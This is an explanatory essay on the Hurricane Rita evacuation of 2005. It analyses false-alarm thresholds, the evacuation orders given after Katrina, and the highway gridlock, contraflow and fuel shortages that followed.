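# Overcorrection after missed warnings: the Hurricane Rita evacuation after Katrina

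## Missed warnings, false alarms and the meaning of overcorrection

Hurricane Rita made landfall near the border of Texas and Louisiana on 24 September 2005, less than a month after Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans. Early forecasts had predicted that it would hit the coast near Galveston and Houston. Officials quoted by the National Weather Service estimated that over 2.5 million people left southeast Texas, many from inland neighbourhoods that the sea could not reach. The storm then turned slightly, sparing Houston a direct hit. The evacuation killed more people than the hurricane did. The counts of evacuation deaths in US Deadly Events' *2005 — Sep 22-24, Hurricane Rita, FL Keys, Louisiana and especially Texas* include 90 and 107, while *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Rita* (Knabb, Brown and Rhome, 2006) attributes seven deaths directly to the storm. Three days after landfall,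 the law professor Dorf (2005) suggested in *Did Houston Officials Learn Too Much from Katrina?* that officials who had just watched New Orleans wait too long had overlooked the danger of a panicked evacuation.

### How a hurricane evacuation works

Officials evacuate coasts mainly because of storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane's winds push ashore. Its height depends on the storm's strength, size and track and on the shape of the coast. A small difference in track can greatly change the surge at a given place. Rita's surge reached perhaps 15 feet around Cameron, Louisiana, just east of where the centre crossed the coast, but gauges along much of the Texas coast to the west recorded a rise of only 3 to 5 feet.

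Planners work out beforehand which land is at risk, usually with SLOSH, a National Weather Service computer model. *Appendix F*, an overview of hurricane evacuation tools, describes SLOSH as the most widely applied flooding model for this purpose. The planner specifies a hurricane's strength, speed and direction, and the model estimates which areas the storm would flood. A surge zone is the coastal land that planners expect the sea to flood in a hurricane of a given strength. Officials can recommend that people leave a named area (a voluntary evacuation) or order them to leave it (a mandatory evacuation), but some people stay even when ordered to go.

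*Planning Considerations* (2019), federal guidance for state and local governments, sets a goal of moving no more people, and moving them no farther, than safety requires. Its default is for people to stay in a sound building where feasible.

Clearance time runs from the evacuation order until the last evacuee is out, or until the approaching hazard ends the operation. It includes the hours people spend packing and securing their homes, as well as the drive and traffic delays. Evacuees need to be out before the wind makes driving dangerous, which happens well before the eye arrives. Early on 23 September, Rita's tropical-storm-force winds extended up to about 180 nautical miles from its centre and the storm was moving at 8 to 10 knots, so those winds could arrive 18 hours or more before the centre. With the clearance time of a large city added, officials have to decide two or three days before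 landfall.

Forecasters cannot pinpoint a hurricane's landfall two or three days ahead. Between 1995 and 2004, official Atlantic forecasts missed a storm's position by an average of 138 nautical miles at two days and 202 at three. Knabb and colleagues put the average errors for Rita at 93 and 120 nautical miles, which was good forecasting but still left room for landfall to shift from one city to the next.

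Clearance time also depends on shadow evacuation, which is departure from areas that officials have not asked people to leave. *Planning Considerations* uses a broader term, "spontaneous evacuees", for anyone who goes without waiting for an order. Shadow evacuees use the same lanes and filling stations as people from the surge zone, and may well leave first. The mandatory order for the Texas coast took effect at 6 p.m. on Wednesday 21 September. The National Weather Service recorded that residents who waited for it found the roads around Houston and Galveston already jammed.

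One remedy is contraflow, which reverses a highway's inbound lanes so that all lanes carry traffic outward. It takes crews, time and state-level planning, and a badly coordinated transition where the reversed lanes end can slow the whole evacuation. It also closes the road to anyone who needs to drive in. *Planning Considerations* notes that where the shoulders are paved and wide enough, outbound traffic can use them instead, leaving the inbound lanes open for emergency crews.

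### Two errors and one threshold

An official deciding whether to order an evacuation three days before a storm is expected can err by waiting, if the storm then hits, or by evacuating people, if it then turns away. A missed warning is a danger that someone signalled, or could have signalled, but that those responsible acted on too late or not at all. A false alarm is a protective action against a danger that does not arrive.

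With a given forecast, an official can choose only the alarm threshold, which is the probability of harm above which to order an evacuation. If the threshold is lower, fewer storms catch people at home, but more evacuations prove unnecessary. To reduce both errors, officials need a better forecast, or a shorter clearance time that lets them wait for one.

*Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* models storm motion from historic Atlantic tracks. In this model, if officials will accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane that strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and in some places over 90%. Because even careful officials will have mostly false alarms, a false alarm alone is very weak evidence that anyone made a mistake. The model also shows that cutting the lead time from 72 to 48 hours for major population centres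 could save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

Meteorologists have a standard way to set the threshold for evacuating. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) illustrates it with a regional governor who must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city. Suppose evacuating costs C whether or not the storm comes, and averts a loss L if it does. Both figures must include suffering as well as money, measured in the same unit.

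| | Storm misses | Storm hits |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | C | C |
| Stay | 0 | L |

Let p be the probability of a hit. Staying costs L if the storm hits and nothing otherwise, so its average cost is pL. Evacuating costs C whether or not the storm hits. Evacuating therefore costs less on average when pL is greater than C, so the rule is to evacuate when p exceeds C/L.

If evacuating costs C = 10 and a hit without evacuation costs L = 200, the threshold for evacuating is 10/200, or 5%. At a 10% chance of a hit, staying has an expected cost of 20 and leaving costs 10, so the governor should evacuate. A governor who follows this rule may order evacuations that prove unnecessary as often as 19 times in 20. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) reaches a similar result using Aesop's fable. A shout costs the village $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at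 $10, while a wolf that takes three sheep costs it $600. The boy should therefore shout at a 10% chance of a wolf, even though up to 90% of his shouts would be false alarms.

Now suppose the evacuation does more harm than the governor thinks, and C is really 40. The threshold becomes 40/200, or 20%. At a 10% chance of a hit, the expected harm is 20 from staying and 40 from leaving, so the evacuation does twice the harm it can be expected to prevent. A governor who believes C is 10 will still order it, because on that estimate the order looks plainly right.

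Fear produces the same mistake by inflating L. A governor who knows that C is 40 would have to imagine a loss of 800 instead of 200 to act at 5%. Underrating the harm of the response by a factor of four therefore lowers the threshold exactly as much as overrating the harm of the storm by a factor of four, and it takes no fear at all. (Officials who expect more blame for a miss than for a false alarm will act sooner as well.)

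Dorf thought Houston's error was to neglect the predictable risks of the evacuation itself, with drivers stuck in traffic without enough food, water or fuel. Dorf did not fault the mayor, Bill White, for urging people to flee, even though the storm later turned. Dorf compared the error with a proposed American rule to require child safety seats for infants on aircraft. The seats could have saved one or two children a year. But parents would have had to buy an extra ticket, and an analysis published in 2003 concluded that if only 5 to 10% of them drove instead, more children would die.

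The simple rule needs some care when the action is an evacuation. C grows with the number of people who leave, because a drive that is a nuisance on an open road becomes dangerous in a day-long traffic jam. L varies by location. People in the surge zone may drown, while those on higher ground inland mostly risk a damaged roof and a week without power. If C is 10 and L is 20 for an inland household, its threshold is 50%. The same forecast can therefore justify evacuating the coast but not the suburbs. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for the next forecast, which may be better when officials still have hours to decide.

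False alarms may also make people less likely to heed the next warning. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that a smaller share of people obey warnings as false alarms become more common. In the simplest version, that share equals the forecast probability at which warnings are issued, so 30% of people heed warnings when the threshold is 30%. If forecast probabilities are evenly spread and acting costs very little compared with the loss, including this effect raises the best threshold from near zero to about 58%. That number is not suitable for a hurricane plan, because it depends on a curve chosen for convenience, and Roulston and Smith call the real relationship poorly understood. In their fuller model, when high-probability forecasts are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cuts the average cost by less than 5%. The work does show that a low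 threshold can be self-defeating if people stop heeding warnings.

### Learning, overcorrection and bad luck

A region may evacuate early because its neighbour evacuated too late, only for the storm to turn away. Outsiders then find it hard to tell whether officials learned something true from the neighbour's disaster, overreacted to it, or made a sound decision that happened to bring no benefit.

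Overescalation is a response that is earlier, wider or stronger than the information available at the time justifies. Overcorrection is overescalation caused by an earlier missed warning. Calling a response an overcorrection therefore requires separate evidence that it was excessive and that the earlier miss caused the excess.

Some policy scholars define excess by its results instead. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* uses "policy overreaction" for a policy that imposes costs, real or perceived, without benefits to offset them. By that standard, the evacuation of Houston became an overreaction when Rita turned, but would have been prudent had the storm stayed on course. The judgment would depend on an upper-level disturbance that nudged the hurricane northward early on Thursday 22 September, hours after the coastal order took effect. The standard is reasonable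 for adding up an evacuation's costs but poor for judging the people who ordered it.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, state that information that arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality. They also showed that people apply this principle badly. They asked 20 students to rate, among other cases, a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the decision scored 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds were the same. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the test with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The gap was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original, and it was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count. Confident verdicts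 on Katrina and Rita from the autumn of 2005 should therefore be given less weight.

People can still learn from outcomes when they were uncertain beforehand. In Baron and Hershey's example, drawing a few cards from a deck is informative only to someone who doesn't already know how many are red. Similarly, Katrina could justify officials in Houston in revising beliefs they had been unsure of, such as how many residents cannot leave without help or how long rescue takes after a flood, and in acting earlier as a result. It gave them no reason to revise their estimates of the odds that Rita would hit Houston or of a suburb's height above sea level.

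Whether the response was excessive should be judged by the forecast available when people made their decisions. In roughly the last four days before landfall, every official forecast had Rita reaching the northwestern Gulf coast as a major hurricane. Knabb and colleagues found that the forecasts of 20 and 21 September ran too far south and were late in predicting the turn. The first hurricane watch, issued about 58 hours before landfall, covered most of the Texas coast. On this evidence, an order to leave the surge zone around Galveston looks like a sound decision with an unlucky outcome, whatever part Katrina played in it.

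The same forecast gave people inland much less reason to leave. Learning should change behaviour where the new knowledge applies, so departures from places with no surge risk look more like overcorrection. The National Weather Service attributed many of the inland departures to fear of a second Katrina, though this is a forecasting office's explanation rather than a measurement. One evacuation can include a well-founded order at the coast and an ill-founded rush thirty miles inland, so a single verdict on the whole evacuation will usually be too coarse.

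It also matters whether anyone had estimated C. If officials had worked out clearance times, fuel, heat and the transport of frail patients, and went ahead anyway, they knowingly chose a low threshold. If nobody had, they underestimated C. But a region that had never planned to move two million people might have made that mistake even without Katrina, in which case the excess would be overescalation but not overcorrection.

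The harder part of identifying an overcorrection is showing that the earlier miss caused it. The best evidence would be a comparison with the response to a similar storm that threatened the same region before the miss, or to a similar forecast in a place where people had no recent disaster in mind. Researchers can also survey evacuees about why they left, although people do not always know. Another test is whether the response weakens over time, since fear should fade with the memory of the disaster while a real lesson should last. This test is flawed in Houston because people also learned from Rita's traffic jams. If fewer people evacuated for a later storm, it could be because the memory of Katrina had faded or because they remembered the traffic.

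## From Katrina to the evacuation orders for Rita, August to September 2005

### What went wrong in New Orleans

Forecasters gave New Orleans fair warning of Katrina. By 10 p.m. on Friday 26 August 2005, about 56 hours before landfall, the National Hurricane Center expected a major hurricane to strike the coast around southeastern Louisiana. It issued a hurricane watch for the city on Saturday morning and a hurricane warning that night. Mayor Ray Nagin called for a voluntary evacuation on Saturday and made it mandatory at about 9:30 on Sunday morning, about 20 hours before landfall.

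More than a million people still drove out of the region in time. But over 100,000 residents of New Orleans had no car, and the city had no working plan to move them. It opened the Superdome, a football stadium, as a refuge of last resort. On Monday floodwalls built by the US Army Corps of Engineers gave way, some of them before the water had reached the top, and about 80% of the city flooded. Federal and state officials had rehearsed for such a flood in July 2004, in an exercise called Hurricane Pam. Tens of thousands of people waited for days at the Superdome and the convention centre while federal, state and local officials struggled to bring in food, water and buses. Well over a thousand people died along the Gulf coast.

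The late order was only one of these failures. An order on Friday night would not have moved people without cars unless someone also sent buses, and the floodwalls would still have failed. But the late order was the easiest mistake for a mayor elsewhere to avoid, because ordering people out a day earlier requires no money or new equipment.

Critics blamed Nagin and Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, for the delay, and Michael Brown, the director of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), for the slow relief. Brown's superiors recalled him to Washington on 9 September, and he resigned three days later. Nagin and Blanco stayed in office. On 13 September President George W. Bush accepted responsibility for the federal failures. The same day, Louisiana's attorney general charged the owners of a nursing home near New Orleans with 34 counts of negligent homicide because they had not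 evacuated residents who then drowned. A jury acquitted the owners two years later. Rita formed less than a week after the charges.

In mid-September 2005, anyone responsible for a town or a nursing home on the Gulf coast had recent examples of what they could personally lose if they were blamed for waiting to evacuate, including a criminal case. Nobody had a comparable example of an official ruined by an evacuation that proved unnecessary. Houston had also seen more of Katrina's effects than most cities, because it had taken in up to 250,000 people who fled the storm. Some were still sleeping in its public shelters when Rita entered the Gulf.

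### What Texas had prepared

Shortly before Katrina, in 2005, the Texas legislature gave mayors and county judges (the elected heads of county government in Texas) the power to order evacuations. Rita was the first storm for which they used it. This is probably why Time's *Texas Gets Ready for Impact* described Galveston's mandatory evacuation as the city's first, even though the city is on a barrier island only eight feet above sea level. The law moved the decision closer to people who knew the area, but it also exposed local officials to more of the blame if they made the wrong choice.

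The state's evacuation plan depended on residents of low-lying coastal land leaving first and those farther inland leaving later, if at all. Planners expected at most 1.25 million evacuees in the Houston area. *Evacuation Planning In Texas Before and After Hurricane Rita* (Eskovitz, 2007), by a researcher for the Texas House of Representatives, reports that studies done before the 2004 hurricane season had found the existing roads sufficient. Officials had ruled out contraflow on the busier highways because it needed too many people and too much organising.

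In June 2005, three months before Rita, the state's emergency managers ran traffic exercises in each of five hurricane regions. According to Eskovitz, the exercises tested whether officials knew their roles and could work together, but not how much traffic the roads could carry. The state therefore had not tested what would happen on the highways if far more people than expected left, with or without an evacuation order.

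A 2005 report by the state's Office of Homeland Security identified eight evacuation routes that needed improvement. The transport department had finished three when Eskovitz wrote, after Rita. The same report recommended a campaign to teach the public evacuation procedures. Emergency managers printed at least 40,000 pamphlets that year with maps of the zones and routes, and put the information on a website. That was roughly one pamphlet for every 30 people the planners expected to evacuate from just the Houston area. The shortage mattered on 21 September, because Houston's mayor told people to leave if they lived in a zone shown on those maps.

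### The forecasts

On Monday 19 September, Rita was a tropical storm in the Bahamas. Knabb and colleagues found that the official forecasts of 18 and 19 September had exceptionally small errors. Those forecasts correctly showed Rita passing through the Florida Straits into the central Gulf and then turning northwest. Early on Tuesday, the tracks from all the reliable computer models shifted south, and the official forecast shifted south too, but by less. Texas officials therefore made their main decisions using forecasts that were less accurate than the ones they had seen a day or two earlier, and they had no way of knowing this.

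The National Hurricane Center's texts from those days are still available on its website and in copies kept by weather enthusiasts. *Hurricane Rita Special Discussion Number 12* (Avila, 2005), a forecaster's note from Tuesday afternoon, lists positions that lead to the Texas coast southwest of Galveston. The forum thread *Hurricane Rita* (fasterdisaster and Brent, 2005) reproduces the forecasts from Tuesday night and early Wednesday, and *Hurricane Rita Discussion Number 17* (Avila, 2005) gives the one from Wednesday afternoon. Connecting each forecast's positions with straight lines gives an approximate landfall.

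| Forecast issued (Central time) | Rita's winds then | Winds forecast shortly before landfall | Forecast landfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 20 September, 1 p.m. | 100 mph | 120 mph | 75 miles southwest of Galveston |
| Tuesday 20 September, 10 p.m. | 110 mph | 140 mph | 60 miles southwest of Galveston |
| Wednesday 21 September, 4 a.m. | 120 mph | 140 mph | 75 miles southwest of Galveston |
| Wednesday 21 September, 4 p.m. | 165 mph | 145 mph | 70 miles southwest of Galveston |
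| What happened: Saturday 24 September, 2:40 a.m. | 115 mph | – | 70 miles east of Galveston |

A landfall to the southwest was close to the worst case for Galveston and Houston. Hurricanes in the northern hemisphere turn anticlockwise, so on this coast the wind drives the sea ashore to the right of the storm's track and pushes it away on the left. In all four forecasts, both cities were to the right of the track. While Rita was still in the Gulf, the weather service Weather Underground pointed out that Houston and Galveston would escape severe surge flooding if the storm came ashore east of Galveston.

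The only contrary evidence came from the main American global model, the GFS, which by Tuesday night had moved its track to near the border of Texas and Louisiana, where Rita eventually made landfall. The forecaster on duty had good reason to give it less weight. The GFS had predicted that the high pressure over Texas, which was steering Rita westward, would already be weakening, but that evening's balloon measurements showed no such change. *Diagnosis of Track Forecast Errors for Tropical Cyclone Rita (2005)*, a later study, found that model runs begun two to four days before landfall persistently placed Rita to the left of its actual track.

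The forecasts of Rita's strength were poorer than those of its path. On Tuesday afternoon the centre predicted winds of about 120 mph by Wednesday evening, but by then they exceeded 170 mph. Knabb and colleagues put the average error of the three-day intensity forecasts at 29 knots, compared with 18 over the previous decade. Forecasters had not expected the storm to strengthen, or later weaken, as fast as it did. Officials on Wednesday had just seen Rita grow much stronger than forecast and had little reason to expect it to weaken before it reached the coast.

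Most residents saw none of this detail. Houston television station KPRC's *20 years after Hurricane Rita* (2025) reports that the centre's forecast cone was then the only track graphic available. Many people misread the cone, which shows where the middle of the storm will probably go. The middle leaves the cone about one time in three.

### The orders, 20 to 22 September

The state settled its timetable for mandatory evacuations early on Tuesday. Galveston had planned to start a voluntary evacuation at 2 p.m. that day, and other towns along the coast followed in the afternoon and evening. Houston ordered everyone out of the public shelters housing Katrina evacuees, many of whom went on to Arkansas.

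Accounts conflict over who ordered Galveston to evacuate. In one account, Galveston County ordered its coastal communities out on Tuesday, with nursing homes to leave from 6 a.m. on Wednesday and everyone else from 6 p.m. Time attributes the order to the city and dates it to Wednesday. Both dates could be right, because officials could have announced on Tuesday an order that took effect on Wednesday. It is harder to establish who issued the order, because the new law allowed both the mayor and the county judge to give one, and a newspaper could have written "Galveston" for either. Only the signed order would settle whether the county acted in its own name, so a separate county order is likely but unproven. In both accounts the islanders were under orders to leave on Wednesday, so who issued the order makes little difference to how the decision should be judged.

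At 9:23 on Wednesday morning, the meteorologist Masters (2005) published *Rita*, a post whose full title asked whether the storm was another Katrina. He reminded readers that the last hurricane to do serious damage in Texas was Alicia in 1983. Alicia was a weak Category 3, on a wind-speed scale that runs from 1 to 5, and it pushed a storm surge of 10 to 12 feet into Galveston. At about 9:30, Houston's mayor, Bill White, ordered the low-lying parts of the city to evacuate, about 65 hours before landfall. Nagin had ordered New Orleans to evacuate at the same time of day, 20 hours before Katrina's landfall.

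*Houston Calls For Mandatory Evacuations In Storm Surge Areas* (2005), a local news report that survives as a copy on a web forum, gives White's wording. Evacuation was mandatory for people in the "storm surge area for a hurricane of this force and above", as shown on the zone maps. It was also mandatory for people in mobile homes, although in other accounts White only recommended that they leave. White encouraged anyone in an area prone to flooding to consider leaving too. People whose common sense led them to "doubt the capacity to withstand high winds" were also to leave. White estimated that as many as a million people might eventually evacuate, and asked employers and schools to close on Thursday and Friday.

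According to the report, residents were to begin leaving at 6 a.m. on Thursday, but White also said they should start as quickly as possible on Wednesday to ease traffic jams. Time reported that the city told people in the low-lying areas to go immediately. Governor Rick Perry urged everyone on the coast from Beaumont to Corpus Christi, some 250 miles, to leave on Wednesday because another day would be too late. He also asked broadcasters there to tell private facilities caring for people with special needs to evacuate their patients at once.

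Officials invoked the devastation of Katrina to persuade people to leave. However, in the remarks that *Houston Calls For Mandatory Evacuations In Storm Surge Areas* attributes to them, White and Perry did not mention New Orleans and warned instead about Rita itself. White spoke of the winds a mobile home could stand, and Perry said Rita would "quite likely be a devastating storm". White also asked people to reach out to neighbours who could not leave without help, and gave a telephone number for anyone who had nobody to ask. That request addressed the failure that had stranded so many people in New Orleans, and it is the clearest sign of Katrina's influence in the announcement.

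The hurricane watch for Texas came at 4 p.m., six and a half hours after White's order. By then Rita was a Category 5. The watch ran from Port Mansfield in southern Texas to Cameron in Louisiana, and Avila wrote that it was issued because the wind field was expected to grow. At 6 p.m. the state's mandatory order for Zone A, the first surge zone to evacuate, took effect along with the state's full traffic plan. The state had already started part of the plan on Highway 6 because the roads were filling.

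Early on Thursday 22 September the models' predicted tracks shifted back north, and the official forecast track moved east, towards the Louisiana border. At 4 a.m. the National Hurricane Center judged in *Hurricane Rita Discussion Number 19* (2005) that Rita was at or close to its peak strength. Officials ordered an immediate evacuation of the Golden Triangle, the industrial area around Beaumont, Port Arthur and Orange. Residents had less than two days to leave, on roads already full of people leaving Houston. At 10 a.m. the centre issued a hurricane warning for the coast from Port O'Connor, southwest of Galveston, to Morgan City, Louisiana. Rita came ashore near the middle of that stretch.

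Some places west of Houston were still evacuating people as the storm turned away from them. Wharton County, which has no coastline, began a mandatory evacuation at 6 a.m. on Thursday, and Victoria County, also inland, followed at 8. Corpus Christi had also ordered a mandatory evacuation and sent buses for hundreds of people without transport, but HeraldNet's *Massive traffic jam in Houston area as Rita closes in* reports that the city downgraded the order to a voluntary one once a direct hit looked unlikely. Reducing the order was easier for Corpus Christi, about 180 miles down the coast from Galveston, than it would have been for Houston, where the warning still applied and people were already on the highways.

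### Troops and supplies

Governments prepared for Rita's aftermath much more thoroughly than they had for Katrina's. FEMA's *Countdown To Landfall* (2006) lists the steps day by day. It is a press release from an agency that needed to repair its reputation, so it is better evidence of what officials sent than of how well it worked.

On Monday, with Rita still in the Bahamas, Perry recalled thousands of Texas National Guard and other emergency personnel from Louisiana. On Tuesday he asked for 1,750 Guard members to wait between Austin and San Antonio, out of the storm's reach, and on Wednesday he authorised activating up to 5,000. The federal transport department provided about 650 buses. The Defense Department assigned six heavy-lift helicopters for search and rescue and made 2,000 active-duty security troops available. By Friday FEMA had 45 truckloads of water, 45 of ice and 25 of meals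 waiting in Texas, with about three times as much in Louisiana. More than 450 medical staff and almost 900 urban search-and-rescue workers were also waiting in Texas. Military aircraft flew more than 3,000 patients out of Beaumont.

Nearly everything on the list was for use after landfall, including the rescue teams, field hospitals, kitchens and high-water vehicles that New Orleans had lacked in the week after Katrina. There was much less for people still on the road. The transport department delivered bulk fuel to facilities along the evacuation routes, the Guard refuelled 260 commercial buses, and the government sent 150 extra airport screeners to Houston to speed up departures by air. The planners had worked hard to prepare for the damage Rita might do but had given little thought to the harm the evacuation itself might cause. Underestimating the harm from an evacuation sets the threshold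 for ordering one too low.

### Were the orders right on what officials knew?

The case for the orders begins with the 4 a.m. forecast on Wednesday, the last full one before White spoke. Its positions and wind radii imply that tropical-storm-force winds would reach Galveston around midday on Friday, making driving dangerous. White made his announcement about 50 hours before that, and the state's Zone A order took effect 42 hours before. Most evacuation traffic was clear of the surge zones by early Friday morning, about a day and a half after the Zone A order took effect. If the storm had followed the forecast, the coast would have emptied only hours before the winds arrived.

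Waiting for better information was therefore a poor option. The forecast that moved the storm away came at about 4 a.m. on Thursday. If officials had waited until then to issue their orders and the track had not moved, they would have had about 32 hours for an evacuation that took roughly 35. Shadow evacuees helped make it this slow, so a better controlled evacuation might have started later and still finished in time. But on Wednesday, officials could not count on both clear roads and a favorable change in the forecast.

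The orders came before the hurricane watch, but they were less hasty than they look, because Houston could not plan to wait for a watch. In 2005, a watch meant that hurricane conditions were possible within 36 hours, and the city needed about that long just to clear its surge zones. The watch for Rita came earlier than usual because the storm was so large and people needed time to prepare before its outer winds arrived. Officials drawing up a timetable on Tuesday could not count on an early watch. Even if they had, waiting for it would have delayed White's announcement only until Wednesday afternoon.

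The forecast error was not unusual. The Wednesday morning forecast put Rita at 28.0° north and 95.5° west by 1 a.m. on Saturday. It was actually at 29.4° north and 93.6° west, about 130 nautical miles away, which is well within the average three-day error of the previous decade. Knabb and colleagues stress that Rita's landfall near the eastern edge of the first watch area shows why people throughout such an area have to prepare. Evacuating only the places nearest the centre of the forecast track would have cleared the coast around Matagorda but not Port Arthur, where the storm struck.

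The orders also broadly followed the existing plan. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Hurricane lessons*, Galveston was meant to leave first and people to the north later. Zone A was to start at 6 p.m. on Wednesday and White's mandatory order at 6 a.m. on Thursday, which would have given the island and the open coast a 12-hour head start. Planners could have chosen much the same hours if Katrina had never happened. Between 85 and 90% of Galveston County left. On this evidence, the mandatory orders for the surge zone were justified and were not an overcorrection, even if fear of becoming the next Nagin hurried the people who gave them.

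The timing of the orders is easier to defend than their wording. White's announcement came eight and a half hours before the traffic plan was fully in force, and it told people to start at once as well as the next morning. Perry told the whole coast to leave on Wednesday. The plan gave Galveston a head start, but two of the state's most prominent officials were publicly advising people not to wait their turn. Michael Lindell, who studied evacuations at Texas A&M University, noted in the Monitor's article that people do not typically leave three days before a storm. The staggered plan relied on that habit, which the appeals to leave on Wednesday discouraged.

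It was also hard for households to tell whether the order applied to them. "A hurricane of this force" meant a Category 4 when White spoke and a Category 5 by early afternoon, and the surge zone for a Category 5 reaches farther inland. People without a zone map could not check whether they lived in the added area. The recommendation for flood-prone areas was even broader. Houston is flat and drains through slow bayous, and Tropical Storm Allison had flooded even its main hospital complex in 2001. Many people far from the coast could reasonably think that White meant them, or decide that their roofs might not withstand the wind.

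The news report of the announcement lists several groups who should leave and nobody who should stay. A sentence telling people in solid houses outside the surge zone to stay home would have been easy to add, and it would have protected the evacuation of the coast. With a possible Category 5 two or three days away, a mayor who told a family to stay would have been blamed if a tree came through the roof, and after the Louisiana charges that was a realistic worry. The omission is therefore defensible as a response to fear of blame rather than as a safety measure, because the forecast gave inland households much less reason to leave.

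White's estimate of up to a million evacuees shows that someone had considered scale, and it was within the plan's figure of 1.25 million. But it counted only people in the coastal and flood-prone areas, leaving out everyone else who heard the warnings. By Wednesday morning officials and the public had seen three weeks of television from New Orleans, and officials could have guessed that more people than usual would leave. Eskovitz makes the same criticism of the road studies, which dated from before Katrina. Nobody seems to have revised the numbers in the three weeks between the storms, though they were the one part of the plan that Katrina had clearly made out of date.

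The inland county orders are the most questionable. Wharton's evacuation began about two hours after the forecast track had moved away from the county, and it put more cars on roads that people from the surge zone needed. County officials had probably decided the evening before, when the track still ran close by. The later warning reached as far west as Port O'Connor, so there was some danger of high wind, but that danger does not usually justify evacuating a county with no coast. These orders fit the definition of overescalation better than anything Galveston or Houston required of the surge zone. It is less certain that Katrina caused them, because Texas county judges first gained the power to order evacuations in 2005, and officials inexperienced with that power might have made the same decision anyway.

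## Gridlock, heat and deaths on the roads, 21 to 24 September 2005

### How the roads filled

Planners had expected about 445,000 vehicles in an evacuation of the Texas coast. About 1.7 million set out ahead of Rita, 3.8 times as many. The number of people who left the Houston area was only a little over double the number planned for. Estimates for the whole Texas coast run as high as 3.7 million people. Planners had apparently allowed for nearly three people per vehicle, but evacuees averaged about two. Some families took every car they had. Public Health Watch (2026) describes the journey of Maya Hart, who drove a pickup from Galveston while her daughters and grandson followed in their own car.

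The first jams formed early on Wednesday afternoon, and HeraldNet's *Houston evacuation criticized* reports that the main routes were almost back to normal by Friday afternoon, about 48 hours later. All the routes together carried an average of roughly 35,000 vehicles an hour over that time. The total was 3.8 times the planned 445,000 vehicles, which would have cleared in about 13 hours at the same rate.

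The effect on drivers grew by more than a factor of 3.8, because a queue forms only when vehicles arrive faster than the road can carry them. Suppose all the routes are one road that can carry 35,000 vehicles an hour, and everyone sets off at an even pace over 24 hours. With 445,000 vehicles, about 18,500 arrive each hour and nobody waits. With 1.7 million, about 71,000 arrive each hour, twice what the road can carry. The queue grows by some 36,000 vehicles an hour, and the last driver waits almost 25 hours.

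Jams also reduce the flow of traffic, because stalled cars block lanes and drivers who keep stopping and starting leave gaps. If the flow in this example falls by a fifth, to 28,000 vehicles an hour, the longest wait rises by half, to about 37 hours. The example ignores differences between highways, but its results are close to what happened. Trips from Houston to Dallas, which normally take less than four hours, averaged 18 to 25 hours, and some evacuees spent 36 hours on the road.

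In the example, each hour that a household delays leaving adds about an hour to its wait. Anyone inland who let the coast go first, as the plan required, could therefore expect a longer journey. Once people could see the roads filling, it made sense for each household to leave at once, even though leaving early was bad for the region because it lengthened the journey for everyone behind.

The order of departure mattered more in Houston than in most cities threatened by hurricanes because of its geography. CBS News reported at the time that two million people in the coastal suburbs had to drive out through a metropolitan area of four million. Galveston Island has one main highway out, Interstate 45, which runs straight through Houston. Drivers from the island needed four or five hours to cover the 50 miles to the city, where they queued behind people who lived on higher ground. Beyond Houston,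 traffic often moved at a few miles an hour. Some drivers covered 10 or 20 miles in nine hours and then turned back, preferring to face the hurricane at home rather than in a car. Tens of thousands of people returned home.

By 10 p.m. on Wednesday the evacuation routes were gridlocked. The Los Angeles Times' *As Rita Nears, Chaos Spreads* describes jams as long as 70 miles on Thursday and blames overlapping orders from towns along 200 miles of coast. Those orders probably made the jams worse, but they cannot have started them, because the roads were already full on Wednesday night.

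### Contraflow and fuel

The inbound lanes of the interstates were almost empty during the jams. Texas had a contraflow plan only for Interstate 37, from Corpus Christi to San Antonio, so officials had to devise one for the highways out of Houston during the evacuation. Governor Perry approved it at 6 a.m. on Thursday. Crews opened the first reversed stretch of Interstate 45 at noon, Interstate 10 at 1 p.m. and US 59 at 6 p.m. By that evening, roughly a day after the first jams, about 425 miles of highway ran one way. Forecasters had moved Rita's expected track away from Houston eight hours before the first reversed lane opened.

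In the example above, doubling the road's capacity from the start would have removed almost the entire queue. Doubling it a day late would have cut the last driver's wait from 25 hours to about 12, but people who had left on Wednesday would already have done most of their waiting. Doubling is also the best case, because the reversed lanes began on the outskirts, at Katy on Interstate 10 and near Porter on US 59, and drivers still had to get through Houston on the ordinary lanes.

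Contraflow also made it harder to leave the highway. Crews barricaded more than 100 entrance and exit ramps to prevent head-on collisions, according to The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?* (2015). A driver who needed petrol, water or a toilet might have to pass several closed exits at walking pace. Officials announced contraflow on US 290, the main road towards Austin, then dropped it on Thursday afternoon because they needed the inbound lanes to bring in supplies. *Lessons From Katrina and Rita* (Litman, 2006) notes that the change stranded many drivers and led others to turn back. The reason was good, but a written plan would have settled before the storm which roads had to stay open for supplies.

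Fuel ran short partly because cars that idled in traffic for a day needed refilling on trips that one tank would normally cover. Hundreds of filling stations in east Texas ran dry. Many tanker drivers had not reported for work, and those who had were stuck in the same jams. One man made 14 stops between Houston and Austin before he found a station with fuel, and got two and a half gallons there. Cars that ran out often stayed in the lane where they stopped, which slowed the traffic further and used up more fuel in the cars behind. The state promised fuel trucks, but they were slow to arrive. Some National Guard tankers had nozzles made for jet aircraft, which did not fit cars.

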